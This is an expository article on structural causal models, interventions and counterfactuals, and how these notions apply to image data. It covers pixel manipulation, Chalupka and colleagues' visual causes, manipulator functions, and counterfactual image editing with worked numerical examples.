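# Interventional and counterfactual images in computer vision, and why they are hard to define for pixel data

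## What do "intervention" and "counterfactual" mean in a causal model?

Computer vision researchers have borrowed the ideas of intervention and counterfactual from the study of cause and effect. An interventional image shows what a camera would record if something in the world were set to a chosen value, such as a street corner if it were raining. A counterfactual image shows how a particular existing photograph would have looked if something had been different. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) built a system for asking counterfactual questions about brain scans, partly in the hope that it would help personalised medicine.

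"Intervention" and "counterfactual" have exact definitions, but they come from a theory about named variables, such as a patient's age or the dose of a drug. The theory is easiest to learn with variables like these before applying it to images.

### The model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In symbols, the variable $X_i$ gets its value from

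$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

The direct causes $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the *parents* of $X_i$, the function $f_i$ is its *mechanism*, and $U_i$ is its *exogenous noise*, which stands for everything that affects $X_i$ but is not named in the model. The sign := means that the computation runs only one way. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations. Each helps to predict the other, but altitude affects temperature, so the model makes altitude a parent of temperature and not the reverse.

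The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps compute. It has no loops, so one can always compute each variable after its causes. The graph shows which variables enter each mechanism, but not the form of the functions.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for $U$. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) treat each setting of the noise as one individual or situation, such as a particular student or a plot of farmland in a particular season. The noise values determine every other variable, so the model's data look random only because the noise varies from case to case.

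An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the mechanism of $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This removes the arrows into $X$ from the graph but keeps the arrows out of it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell trace the idea to economics, where Trygve Haavelmo simulated interventions in 1943 by modifying equations, and Strotz and Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation that determines $X$ in 1960. Softer interventions alter a mechanism without fixing its output, but $do$ here always means setting a variable to a constant.

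Saying that an intervention "leaves every other mechanism alone" assumes that the world is made of parts that someone could change one at a time. That assumption is usually plausible for the dose of a drug.

### Seeing, setting and looking back

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest level covers questions about which things are observed together. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records alone that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss too. These questions are expressed with the conditional probability $P(Y \mid X = x)$.

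The middle level concerns what happens to $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$, written $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. Records can be misleading here. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

Questions at the top level concern one case whose outcome is already known. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a driver who takes a surface street home, arrives after an hour and wishes they had taken the freeway. How long the freeway would have taken can't be written as the expected driving time given $do(\text{freeway})$ and a driving time of one hour, because "driving time" would mean both the hour that passed and the unknown time on the freeway. Counterfactuals therefore use a separate symbol, $Y_x(u)$, for the value $Y$ would take in case $u$ if $X$ were set to $x$. The known hour can then serve as evidence about traffic that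 evening. For example, a brush fire may have slowed traffic everywhere, in which case the freeway would have been slow too. No experiment can answer the question directly, since nobody can drive both roads on the same evening.

### One patient, worked through

Let $X$ record whether a patient took a drug (1) or not (0), and let $Y$ be the patient's score on a health scale. The mechanism of $Y$ is

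$$Y := 2X + U,$$

where $U$, the patient's general condition, is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability. A coin toss decides who takes the drug. One patient took it and scored 3. What would that patient have scored without it?

The records of untreated patients show scores of $-1$, $0$ and $1$, which average 0. Withholding the drug from everyone, $do(X = 0)$, makes $Y$ equal to $U$ across the whole population, and the average is again 0. Seeing and setting agree here because the coin ignores the patients' condition. But an average over other people does not answer a question about this patient. For that, the theory prescribes three steps:

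1. *Abduction* infers the exogenous noise from what happened. Since $3 = 2 \times 1 + U$, this patient has $U = 1$.
2. *Action* replaces the mechanism of $X$ by the constant 0.
3. *Prediction* runs the altered model with the inferred noise: $Y = 2 \times 0 + 1 = 1$.

The counterfactual score is 1. The patient was in better condition than most and would have remained so without the drug.

This procedure is still the standard one. *Transporting the Past* (2026) describes it in general form and cautions that it suits questions about manipulation from outside, because the second step removes the mechanism that actually produced $X$. The paper focuses on an alternative, the "backtracking" counterfactual, which keeps every mechanism and changes the noise instead.

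Abduction sometimes leaves more than one possible value for the noise. The three steps then use a probability distribution over the noise and return a distribution of answers. Suppose the clinic recorded a score of 1 for another patient but not whether that patient took the drug. Either the patient did not take the drug and $U = 1$, or the patient took it and $U = -1$. These two cases are equally probable, so the patient's score without the drug would have been 1 or $-1$, each with probability 1/2.

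The same steps work when there are more variables in between. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell consider a student, Joe, in a model where time in an after-school programme ($X$) affects homework ($H$), and both affect an exam score, $Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$. All three variables are measured in standard deviations above the average. Joe has $X = 0.5$, $H = 1$ and $Y = 1.5$, which gives $U_Y = 0.75$. If his homework value had doubled to $H = 2$, his score would have been $0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9$. His time in the programme stays at 0.5 because intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

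### Confounding and identifiability

Now suppose the clinic no longer uses a coin toss, and exactly the patients in the best condition, those with $U = 1$, take the drug. The mechanism of $Y$ has not changed, but every treated patient now scores 3, while the untreated ones score $-1$ or $0$. The gap between the two averages is 3.5 points, although the drug still adds only 2.

| Question about $X = 0$ | Notation | Coin decides $X$ | Condition decides $X$ |
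|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of patients seen without the drug | $E[Y \mid X = 0]$ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average score if nobody gets the drug | $E[Y \mid do(X = 0)]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the patient with $X = 1$, $Y = 3$, had $X$ been 0 | $Y_0(u)$ | 1 | 1 |

Confounding means that two variables share a cause that is not explicitly included in the model, as the drug and the score now share the patient's condition. The shared cause makes them vary together in the data, whether or not either affects the other. Many accounts rule out confounding by assuming that the noise terms are independent of one another, as Schölkopf and colleagues do in their definition of a structural causal model.

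The distortion can reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug that physicians give mostly to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population have a natural resistance to the disease. Of those who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 per cent if no one were, because it harms patients without the resistance. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, and the answer is about 2 per cent.

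All of these numbers can be calculated from the full model, but scientists seldom have it. They have data and some assumptions, which may not be enough to determine the number they want. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. If its value differs between two such models, collecting more data of the same kind will not show which value is correct.

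Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of two models that produce the same observed data and the same average treatment effect but imply different counterfactuals. In the first model, one fair coin decides whether a patient is treated, and a second, independent fair coin decides whether the patient survives. The second model uses the same coins, but treated patients survive if the second coin lands heads, and untreated patients survive if it lands tails. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome occurs in a quarter of cases, and a randomised trial would find no average effect. But if a patient was treated and died, the first model implies that the patient would also have died without treatment, while the second implies that the patient would have survived.

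Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. For almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels unanswered, and this limit also applies to images. Answering those questions requires further assumptions. Bareinboim (2025) therefore describes causal inference as a procedure that takes a question, assumptions and data, and reports whether the assumptions and data suffice to compute an answer.

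### Images and the models that produce them

A digital image is a rectangular grid of pixels, each represented by one or more numbers. A grey pixel needs one number for its brightness, and a colour pixel usually needs three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is therefore an array of 196,608 numbers.

A generative model learns from a large collection of images how to turn random numbers into new images of the same kind. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a range of plausible short codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image from such a code. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise. A normalising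 flow turns simple random numbers into an image through a chain of reversible transformations. Running the chain backwards recovers the numbers behind an image, which makes abduction easy, as Basis' *Deep structural causal model counterfactuals* points out.

The random numbers that go into a generator resemble the exogenous noise of a causal model, but the two are the same only if someone has built the generator as a mechanism, with parents and a place in a graph. Pawlowski and colleagues say that ordinary generators, including autoencoders, adversarial networks and flows, reach only the bottom level, association, even when they faithfully capture the distribution of their training images. Such a generator can learn that grey hair and wrinkles go together in photographs without containing anything that corresponds to making a person older.

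Adding a causal model to the generator works when someone has already named the variables. Pawlowski and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits, which they designed so that the thickness of the pen stroke determines its brightness. Each image came with separate, labelled values for thickness and brightness, so $do(\text{thickness} = t)$ had a clear meaning.

A photograph from a phone has no such labels. In the usual model, described in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a function $g$ turns a small number of hidden variables $S$, such as a person's age or the direction of the light, into a large number of observed values, $X = g(S)$. The variables that people want to change are in $S$, but the file contains only $X$. Age affects thousands of these values at once, as do the lighting, the pose and the lens, and no position in the array stores age itself. Schölkopf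 and colleagues observe that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given, whereas raw data of this sort contain no direct information about causes. The definitions above all begin with a named variable $X$, so $do(X = x)$ has no meaning for an image until someone decides what $X$ is.

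## What happens if the intervention is on the pixels themselves?

The simplest choice is to let $X$ be a pixel, or the whole array of pixels. The meaning of $do(X = x)$ is then clear, and anyone with an image editor can carry it out. But the operation changes only the image file, not the street or face that the camera recorded.

### From the scene to the viewer

A photograph comes at the end of a chain of causes. Light leaves the scene, the camera turns it into numbers, a file stores the numbers, and a person or a computer program looks at the result. Deutsch, Moënne-Loccoz and colleagues (2026), in *PPISP*, write the camera's part of this chain as

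$$I = F(L; \Theta),$$

where $L$ is the light arriving from the scene, $\Theta$ stands for the camera's properties and settings, and $I$ is the finished image. They approximate $F$ with four steps: exposure, the darkening that a lens produces towards the corners, colour correction, and a curve that converts light at the sensor into pixel values. Exposure multiplies all the light by $2^{\Delta t}$, so raising $\Delta t$ by one doubles it everywhere. Real cameras do more than this. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual operations, which include filling in missing colours, reducing noise and compressing the picture into a format such as JPEG.

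A pixel manipulation changes the stored or displayed image but not the scene. It replaces everything $F$ would have computed with fixed numbers, so the image no longer depends on the light or the camera. The causal arrows run only from the scene to the image, so nothing earlier in the chain changes, though people who look at the image may react differently.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a fake picture spread online that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. The bridge was fine, but Network Rail stopped services across it for about an hour and a half while it inspected it for safety, which delayed 32 trains, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) records that the transport minister Lord Hendy later told Parliament that Network Rail had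 treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report.

### Why neighbouring pixels match

Changing one pixel does not change its neighbours. In almost any photograph, the brightness of one pixel is a good guide to the brightness of the next, but this is because they share causes in the scene, not because they influence each other.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe a model from the 1990s, due to Ruderman, that shows how this works. Imagine dropping flat cardboard shapes at random onto a floor, each painted a random shade of grey, with later shapes partly covering earlier ones. Two points on the same shape have the same shade, and points on different shapes have unrelated shades. In a picture of the floor, the correlation between two pixels a distance $x$ apart is

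$$C(x) = C_0 \, P_{\text{same}}(x),$$

where $C_0$ is the correlation within a shape and $P_{\text{same}}(x)$ is the probability that both pixels show the same shape. If adjacent pixels do so 95 per cent of the time and distant ones 10 per cent of the time, their correlations are $0.95\,C_0$ and $0.10\,C_0$. In real scenes, the points of one object also tend to share a material and similar lighting.

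In this model, no pixel directly affects another, so overwriting a pixel after the picture is taken changes only that pixel. Repainting a shape beforehand would change every visible pixel of that shape.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, define variables as *causally independent* if, for every setting of the exogenous noise, fixing some of them does not change the values of the others. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that this describes pixels accurately and is not just a convenient approximation. Covering part of an image with a coloured patch disrupts the correlations in the data, but the uncovered pixels keep their values.

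They extend the argument to a real object placed in front of the subject, but it is weaker in that case. Unlike a patch pasted into the image file, a real object can cast a shadow on things beside it. It can also change the light entering a camera with automatic exposure, which may then brighten or darken the entire picture. Deutsch and colleagues include in their model a controller that sets the exposure from the light in the whole view.

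The effect also depends on where in the chain the change occurs. Most colour sensors record only one colour at each point, and the camera works out the other two from neighbouring readings. Overwriting one sensor reading before that step would alter several pixels in the finished file. Chockler and Halpern give another exception, in which two imaginary pixels are wired so that switching one on switches the other off. They point out that current methods for explaining image classifiers ignore such connections.

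### Images as causes of behaviour

Pixel manipulation is most useful when the question is how an image affects its viewer. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) develops a theory for this case. In one of its examples, moving a barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather, but seeing the needle can cause someone to pack an umbrella.

In Chalupka and colleagues' model, hidden variables $H$ produce an image $I$. The image then affects a behaviour $T$, which either happens ($T = 1$) or does not ($T = 0$). Some of the hidden variables, $H_c$, may also affect $T$ directly and so confound the image and the behaviour. By assumption, the behaviour comes after the image and the image contains no representation of it, so $T$ cannot cause $I$.

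The operation $man(I = i)$ changes the pixels to those of image $i$ and leaves the hidden variables alone. The probability of the behaviour is then

$$P(T \mid man(I = i)) = \sum_{h} P(T \mid I = i, H_c = h)\, P(H_c = h).$$

For someone who merely comes across image $i$, it is

$$P(T \mid I = i) = \sum_{h} P(T \mid I = i, H_c = h)\, P(H_c = h \mid I = i).$$

Only the last factor differs. An image is evidence about the circumstances that produced it when it arose naturally, but not when an experimenter put it there.

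Their running example uses black-and-white images that may contain bars. A vertical bar is a complete column of black pixels, and a horizontal bar is a complete row. A fair coin $H_1$ decides whether there is a vertical bar, and another fair coin $H_2$ decides whether there is a horizontal one. To make this concrete, suppose that $T = 1$ means a viewer presses a button and $H_1 = 1$ means a buzzer sounds. The buzzer makes the screen draw a vertical bar, and the viewer can also hear it. With illustrative numbers, let

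$$P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3\,[\text{horizontal bar}] + 0.5\,[H_1 = 1],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its content is true and 0 otherwise.

| Image | Observed: $P(T = 1 \mid I)$ | After manipulation: $P(T = 1 \mid man(I))$ |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.65 |

When a vertical bar appears naturally and by itself, the buzzer is sounding, and the viewer presses the button with probability 0.6. If an experimenter draws the same bar, the buzzer sounds only half the time, so the probability of a press is $(0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35$. A blank screen gives the same probability. The vertical bar is the better predictor of the two, but drawing or erasing it doesn't change how likely the viewer is to press the button.

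These probabilities describe an occasion chosen at random. If someone erases a vertical bar that the screen has just drawn, the buzzer is still sounding, so the probability stays at 0.6. Here the question is about one known case, as in the counterfactuals about patients and drivers.

Chalupka and colleagues use the two columns to sort images in two ways. The *observational partition* groups images that have the same $P(T \mid I)$, and the *causal partition* groups images that have the same $P(T \mid man(I))$. This example has four observational classes and two causal ones. The *visual cause* $C$ is the variable whose value is an image's causal class, which here is determined by whether the image contains a horizontal bar. A *spurious correlate* $S$ separates the observational classes within a causal class. Here, $S$ is whether the image contains a vertical bar.

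Together, $C$ and $S$ contain all the information in the image about $T$, and Chalupka and colleagues prove that no variable with lower entropy (a measure of how much information it takes to state a variable's value) does the same. But $C$ and $S$ do not always cleanly separate causal from non-causal information. Suppose every image is either all black or all white, and a hidden variable affects both the colour and the behaviour. Both partitions then have the same two classes, so $S$ adds no information to $C$, and the visual cause still predicts the behaviour partly through the hidden variable.

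### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. The images with observed probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 form one causal class, and those with 0.4 and 0.9 form the other. The Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this. Among all the distributions of this form that produce a given observational partition, almost all produce a causal partition in which each class consists of whole observational classes. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line across a square has no area.

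The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. A grid of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images, far too many to test. But if images with the same observed probability also have the same causal effect, an experimenter needs to test only one image from each observational class, or four in the two-bar example. Each result labels the other images of that class in the data, and a neural network trained on those labels can predict the effects of new images.

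The proof compares two images, $i$ and $j$, that have different causal effects. Those effects depend only on how the viewer responds to each image in each hidden state, $P(T \mid I, H)$, and on how common the hidden states are, $P(H)$. The observed probabilities also depend on how often each hidden state produces each image, $P(I \mid H)$. So Chalupka and colleagues hold the first two fixed and vary the third. For $i$ and $j$ to have the same observed probability, the numbers in $P(I \mid H)$ must satisfy a polynomial equation.

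This equation can fail, for instance when both images arise only in a single hidden state in which the viewer responds to them differently. Because it is a polynomial equation that is not true everywhere, its solution set has measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the solutions for all pairs together also have measure zero. Integrating over the quantities held fixed extends this result to the whole space of distributions. The full proof first restricts that space to distributions with the given observational partition, then repeats the argument.

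The exceptions are easy to construct. If the horizontal bar and the buzzer each add 0.3 to the probability of pressing the button, the observed probabilities are 0.1 with no bars, 0.4 with either bar alone, and 0.7 with both. An image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar then fall into the same observational class, but their probabilities after manipulation are 0.25 and 0.55, respectively. An experimenter who tested only one of them would assign the wrong effect to the other.

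Such a coincidence is improbable when the probabilities arise naturally, but people who design experiments tend to choose symmetric values. Chalupka and colleagues describe the vertical bar as being as strongly correlated with $T$ as the horizontal one. Taken literally, with two independent fair coins, that puts the example in the exceptional set. Near-coincidences are also a problem when data are limited, because telling an observed probability of 0.39 from one of 0.41 with reasonable confidence takes nearly 5,000 observations of each class.

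The theorem also assumes that the variables take discrete values. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins. It also raises the problem that if every image has a slightly different effect, each causal class contains only one image, and the visual cause is no different from the image itself. Images can always be partitioned by approximately equal effects, but someone has to decide how much difference to ignore.

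*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proves a version of the theorem for effects that also have many dimensions. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) presents a more general method that recovers the same causal classes as a special case.

### Changing a feature by changing pixels

Chalupka and colleagues write, "Pixels do not cause the features of an image, they constitute them." They compare this to the way atoms constitute a table. A row of black pixels likewise constitutes a horizontal bar rather than causing it. An experimenter can manipulate a cause and its effect separately, at least to some extent, as with the barometer needle and the weather, but cannot add or remove a bar without changing the pixels.

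This is why they write $man$ for changes to pixels and keep $do$ for features such as $C$. For the drug in the earlier example, $do(X = 0)$ replaced one mechanism and left the others in place. A bar has no separate mechanism to replace, so the operation needs a new definition. Suppose image $i$ has $C = c$ and $S = s$. Their Definition 8 takes $do(C = c')$ to be a manipulation $man(I = i')$, where $i'$ is an image with

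$$C(i') = c' \quad \text{and} \quad S(i') = s.$$

The intervention changes the pixels so that the visual cause takes its new value and the spurious correlate stays the same.

An image with one horizontal and one vertical bar shows what the second condition adds. Painting the entire row white removes the horizontal bar, but it also leaves a gap in the column, so the vertical bar no longer counts as a bar. This is a legitimate pixel manipulation, but it is not $do(C = 0)$, which requires leaving the pixel at the crossing black.

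Sometimes no image has the desired values of both $C$ and $S$. Chalupka and colleagues mention a case where $C$ is the average brightness of an image and $S$ is the presence of certain shapes. Making the image as bright as possible turns every pixel white, which leaves no shapes. They do not see this as a special problem for images, since physical constraints often limit interventions on ordinary variables even more. That seems right, but the obstacle here is stronger than a physical one, because no equipment could ever produce an all-white image that contains a shape.

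The definition also depends on the behaviour being studied, because $C$ and $S$ are both defined relative to $T$. If the same viewer had to name the picture instead of pressing a button, other features might matter, and an edit that previously counted as $do(C = c')$ might no longer count. Features unrelated to $T$ can change freely.

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they show people images to measure the effect of one attribute. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, explain that the ideal comparison would add or remove the attribute and hold everything else in the image fixed. But the attribute is a function of the image, so fixing the whole image fixes the attribute too. They instead choose a list of features, $\phi$, and compare images that match on those features. The list can't capture every aspect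 of the image, because matching on it would then fix the attribute again, but the estimated effect may include the influence of anything the list omits.

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025) estimates how a night-time setting affects how violent a protest photograph looks. Annotators had recorded both features for more than 9,000 photographs. Night-time scenes looked more violent, with a correlation of 0.213, but they were also more likely to contain fire, smoke and police. To adjust for these other features, Imai and Nakamura passed each photograph through Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used the model's internal representation of it. The estimated effect of night-time fell by more than half after this adjustment.

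Unlike the viewer with the buzzer, the annotators were judging the pictures, so the confusion was between features inside the images. Some of the remaining effect may be real, since darkness could itself make a scene look more threatening. Imai and Nakamura did not relight the photographs and ask for new judgements, so they did not directly check the size of that effect.

### Which image is closest?

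Definition 8 usually allows many images. To pick one, Chalupka and colleagues define a *manipulator function*,

$$M_C(i, k) = \arg\min_{\hat{\imath}\,:\,C(\hat{\imath}) = k} d(i, \hat{\imath}),$$

which returns the image closest to $i$ among all those in causal class $k$. The function $d$ measures the distance between two images.

Choosing the closest image is a rule of thumb for leaving other features unchanged, and it can fail. In the crossed-bars example, on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, whitening any one pixel of the row makes the row incomplete, so there are ten closest images without a horizontal bar. Nine of them keep the vertical bar, but the one with the white pixel at the crossing loses it. The manipulator function ranks all ten equally. A person would probably still see a horizontal bar with a small gap in any of them.

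The result also depends on $d$. A common family of distances is

$$\lVert x - y \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of the same pixel in the two images. Compare two edits on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One edit changes a single pixel by 1, and the other changes a hundred pixels by 0.05 each. With $p = 1$ their distances from the original are 1 and 5, so the single-pixel edit is closer. With $p = 2$ they are 1 and 0.5, so the widespread edit is closer. With $p = 1.5$ they are 1 and about 1.08, which is almost a tie.

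In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in real photographs edited to change a classifier's answer. With $p = 2$ the changes spread into the background, and with $p = 1$ some individual pixels took on unnatural, extreme colours. They proposed $p = 1.5$ as a compromise and asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge versions of 94 images. The participants found 38.2 per cent of the $p = 1.5$ versions realistic, compared with 33.8 per cent for $p = 2$ and 23.5 per cent for $p = 1$. They rated $p = 1.5$ and $p = 2$ almost equally on whether the edits introduced meaningful features of the new class.

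Even a very small distance does not guarantee a sensible picture. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), the closest handwritten digits with a different label were barely distinguishable from the originals, whether distance was measured with $p = 1$ or $p = 2$. Restricting the search to images already in the dataset produced recognisable digits of the new class, but they were much farther from the originals. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports results under four measures, including LPIPS, which agrees with people's judgements of similarity better than these distances do. Its method still searches with $p = 2$, because that worked slightly better.

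Chalupka and colleagues also used $p = 2$ and tested their manipulator function in two experiments. The first, called GRATING, used computer-generated images with bars and random noise. A small neural network learned to predict the visual cause, and an algorithm searched for nearby images that the network placed in the opposite class. The researchers then looked up the true effect of each new image, added it to the training data and trained the network again. The share of manipulations that failed to change the cause of the behaviour fell from almost 40 per cent at first to about 6 per cent after 20 rounds. The system had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and to ignore vertical ones, which the researchers knew was correct because they had built the images.

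The second experiment used handwritten digits, and the behaviour was a person's answer to a question such as whether an image contains a 7. Chalupka and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the ten digits and had each one alter 1,000 images to create or remove its digit. In each round, 200 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the results. Five people labelled each image, and the majority label was used.

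Failures again became less common over successive rounds. The average distance between the original and altered images grew, whereas in GRATING it had stayed almost constant. Small changes were often enough to change the network's answer while people still read the original digit. To turn a 9 into a 0 that people would accept, the manipulator had to remove and add whole pen strokes.

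## What is an interventional image of a scene?

An interventional image of a scene is the image the scene produces after a factor in it, such as a person's age, is changed. For example, deciding to write a 0 instead of a 9 changes all the necessary pixels at once. Defining such an image requires a causal model of the factors and a function that turns them into a picture.

### From factors to pixels

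Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, call this combination an *augmented structural causal model*. It consists of an ordinary structural causal model of labelled factors, $V = (V_1, \dots, V_n)$, and one extra variable, the image $I$, with its own mechanism:

$$I := f_I(V, U_I).$$

The image noise $U_I$ stands for everything that affects the picture and has no label. The image mechanism $f_I$ first combines this noise with the labelled factors to produce unlabelled features, such as wrinkles or a smile, and then turns all the features into pixels. Because wrinkles can depend on age, an intervention on age can change them even though they have no label.

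Pan and Bareinboim also assume that anyone could in principle read the labelled factors off the image without error, so there is a function $h$ with $V = h(I)$. They let each factor take only finitely many values, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy because "young" or "old" is easier to read from a face than an age in years. The assumption is reasonable for a smile in a close-up portrait but fails for the colour of hair hidden under a hat.

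A labelled factor is therefore a function of the pixels, like the bars in Chalupka and colleagues' images, but here it also causes the pixels and has its own mechanism, which an intervention can replace. The function $h$ recovers the factors but not the noise that helped produce them. For example, a photograph of a grey-haired old man does not show whether he was already grey when he was young.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) credits this model with formally separating how factors affect one another from how they become pixels, two processes that early image generators often conflated. However, the model requires someone to supply labels. *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* aims to reduce the dependence on labels by bringing causal editing to large text-to-image models.

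Drawing an interventional image from the model takes four steps: draw the noise, set $X$ to $x$, compute the remaining factors in causal order, and apply $f_I$. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, sort the remaining factors into two groups. One group, $D$, contains the *descendants* of $X$, which are the factors that $X$ affects directly or through other factors. The other group, $N$, contains everything else, including the causes of $X$. The resulting image is

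$$I_x = f_I(x, D_x, N, U_I).$$

Only $D$ has the subscript $x$, because the intervention cannot change $N$ or the image noise. The interventional distribution $P(I \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution of $I_x$ as the noise varies across the population.

### Old faces and aged faces

Pan and Bareinboim illustrate the model with an imaginary collection of portraits in which most of the old people are men and most of the young people are women. Let $F = 1$ mean female and $F = 0$ male, $Y = 1$ young and $Y = 0$ old, and $H = 1$ grey hair and $H = 0$ any other colour. (Their definition gives the two age codes the other way round, but their data and their queries need this version.) The mechanisms are

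$$Y := U_Y, \qquad F := U_F \oplus U_Y, \qquad H := \begin{cases} U_{H_1} & \text{if } Y = 0 \\ U_{H_2} & \text{if } Y = 1, \end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The four noise terms are independent. Each equals 1 with probability 0.4, except $U_{H_2}$, for which the probability is 0.2.

So 60 per cent of the people are old, and 40 per cent of the old and 20 per cent of the young have grey hair. Age and gender do not affect each other, but $U_Y$ enters both mechanisms and confounds them. For old people $U_Y = 0$, so $F = U_F$ and 40 per cent are women. For young people $U_Y = 1$, which flips $U_F$, so 60 per cent are women. The share of women in the whole collection is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

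The intervention $do(Y = 0)$ makes everyone old. It replaces the mechanism for age but leaves $U_Y$ unchanged. Because $U_Y$ still helps determine gender, the share of women stays at 48 per cent. The hair mechanism receives $Y = 0$ for everybody, so 40 per cent have grey hair.

| Images | Distribution | Women | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | $P(I)$ | 48% | 32% |
| The old faces in it | $P(I \mid Y = 0)$ | 40% | 40% |
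| Everyone made old | $P(I \mid do(Y = 0))$ | 48% | 40% |
| One young man without grey hair, made old | $P(I_{Y=0} \mid I = i)$ | 0% | 40% |

The last row is a counterfactual because it starts from a particular photograph $i$. The photograph's labels imply that $U_Y = 1$ and $U_F = 1$, so the man remains a man. They give no information about $U_{H_1}$, the noise that decides whether he would be grey when old, so the model gives him grey hair with probability 0.4. Other models that fit the same data give a different probability. The features that age does not affect, such as the shape of his ears, should also stay as they are in the photograph.

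Averaging the counterfactuals over all the original photographs gives back the interventional distribution:

$$P(I_x = i') = \sum_i P(I_x = i' \mid I = i)\, P(I = i).$$

The reverse does not hold, because a set of aged portraits could have exactly the right mixture of faces without showing which aged face belongs to which original person.

### Reweighting photographs

Under one further assumption, the interventional images in this example are just ordinary pictures of old people in different proportions. Suppose the image noise $U_I$ is independent of the noise behind the factors. Then

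$$P(I \mid do(Y = 0)) = 0.48\, P(I \mid Y = 0, F = 1) + 0.52\, P(I \mid Y = 0, F = 0).$$

Among the old faces in the collection, the weights are 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men. Counting each old woman 1.2 times and each old man about 0.87 times turns this distribution into the interventional one, without an image generator.

The general formula is

$$P(I \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(I \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z),$$

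where $Z$ is a set of recorded variables that $X$ does not affect and that accounts for all the confounding between $X$ and the image. Conditioning would use $P(Z = z \mid X = x)$ in place of $P(Z = z)$, which is also how observing an image differed from manipulating it in the buzzer example. Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand*, turn the formula into a procedure. They train one generative model to produce values of $Z$ and another to produce an image from $X$ and $Z$, then feed the output of the first into the second. They prove that networks of such models can sample from any interventional distribution that is identifiable from the data and the causal graph.

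The independence assumption can fail, and Pan and Bareinboim do not make it. Suppose the old people in the collection sat under harsher studio lights. The lighting has no label, so it belongs to $U_I$, which is now correlated with $U_Y$. Making a person older would not change the lighting, but a generator trained on these photographs would learn to associate old faces with harsh light, and adjusting for gender would not correct this.

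Chen and colleagues tested how image generators handle a hidden confounder. They used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. They resampled it so that a label hidden from the generators ("Attractive") influenced both whether a face was young and whether it wore heavy makeup. In the resampled data, 31 per cent of the young faces and 46 per cent of the others wore heavy makeup. Intervening on youth reverses the order, with heavy makeup on 46 per cent of young faces and 33 per cent of the others. A variational autoencoder, an adversarial network and a diffusion model all reproduced the misleading order in the resampled data. The autoencoder put heavy makeup on 30 per cent of its young faces and 46 per cent of the others.

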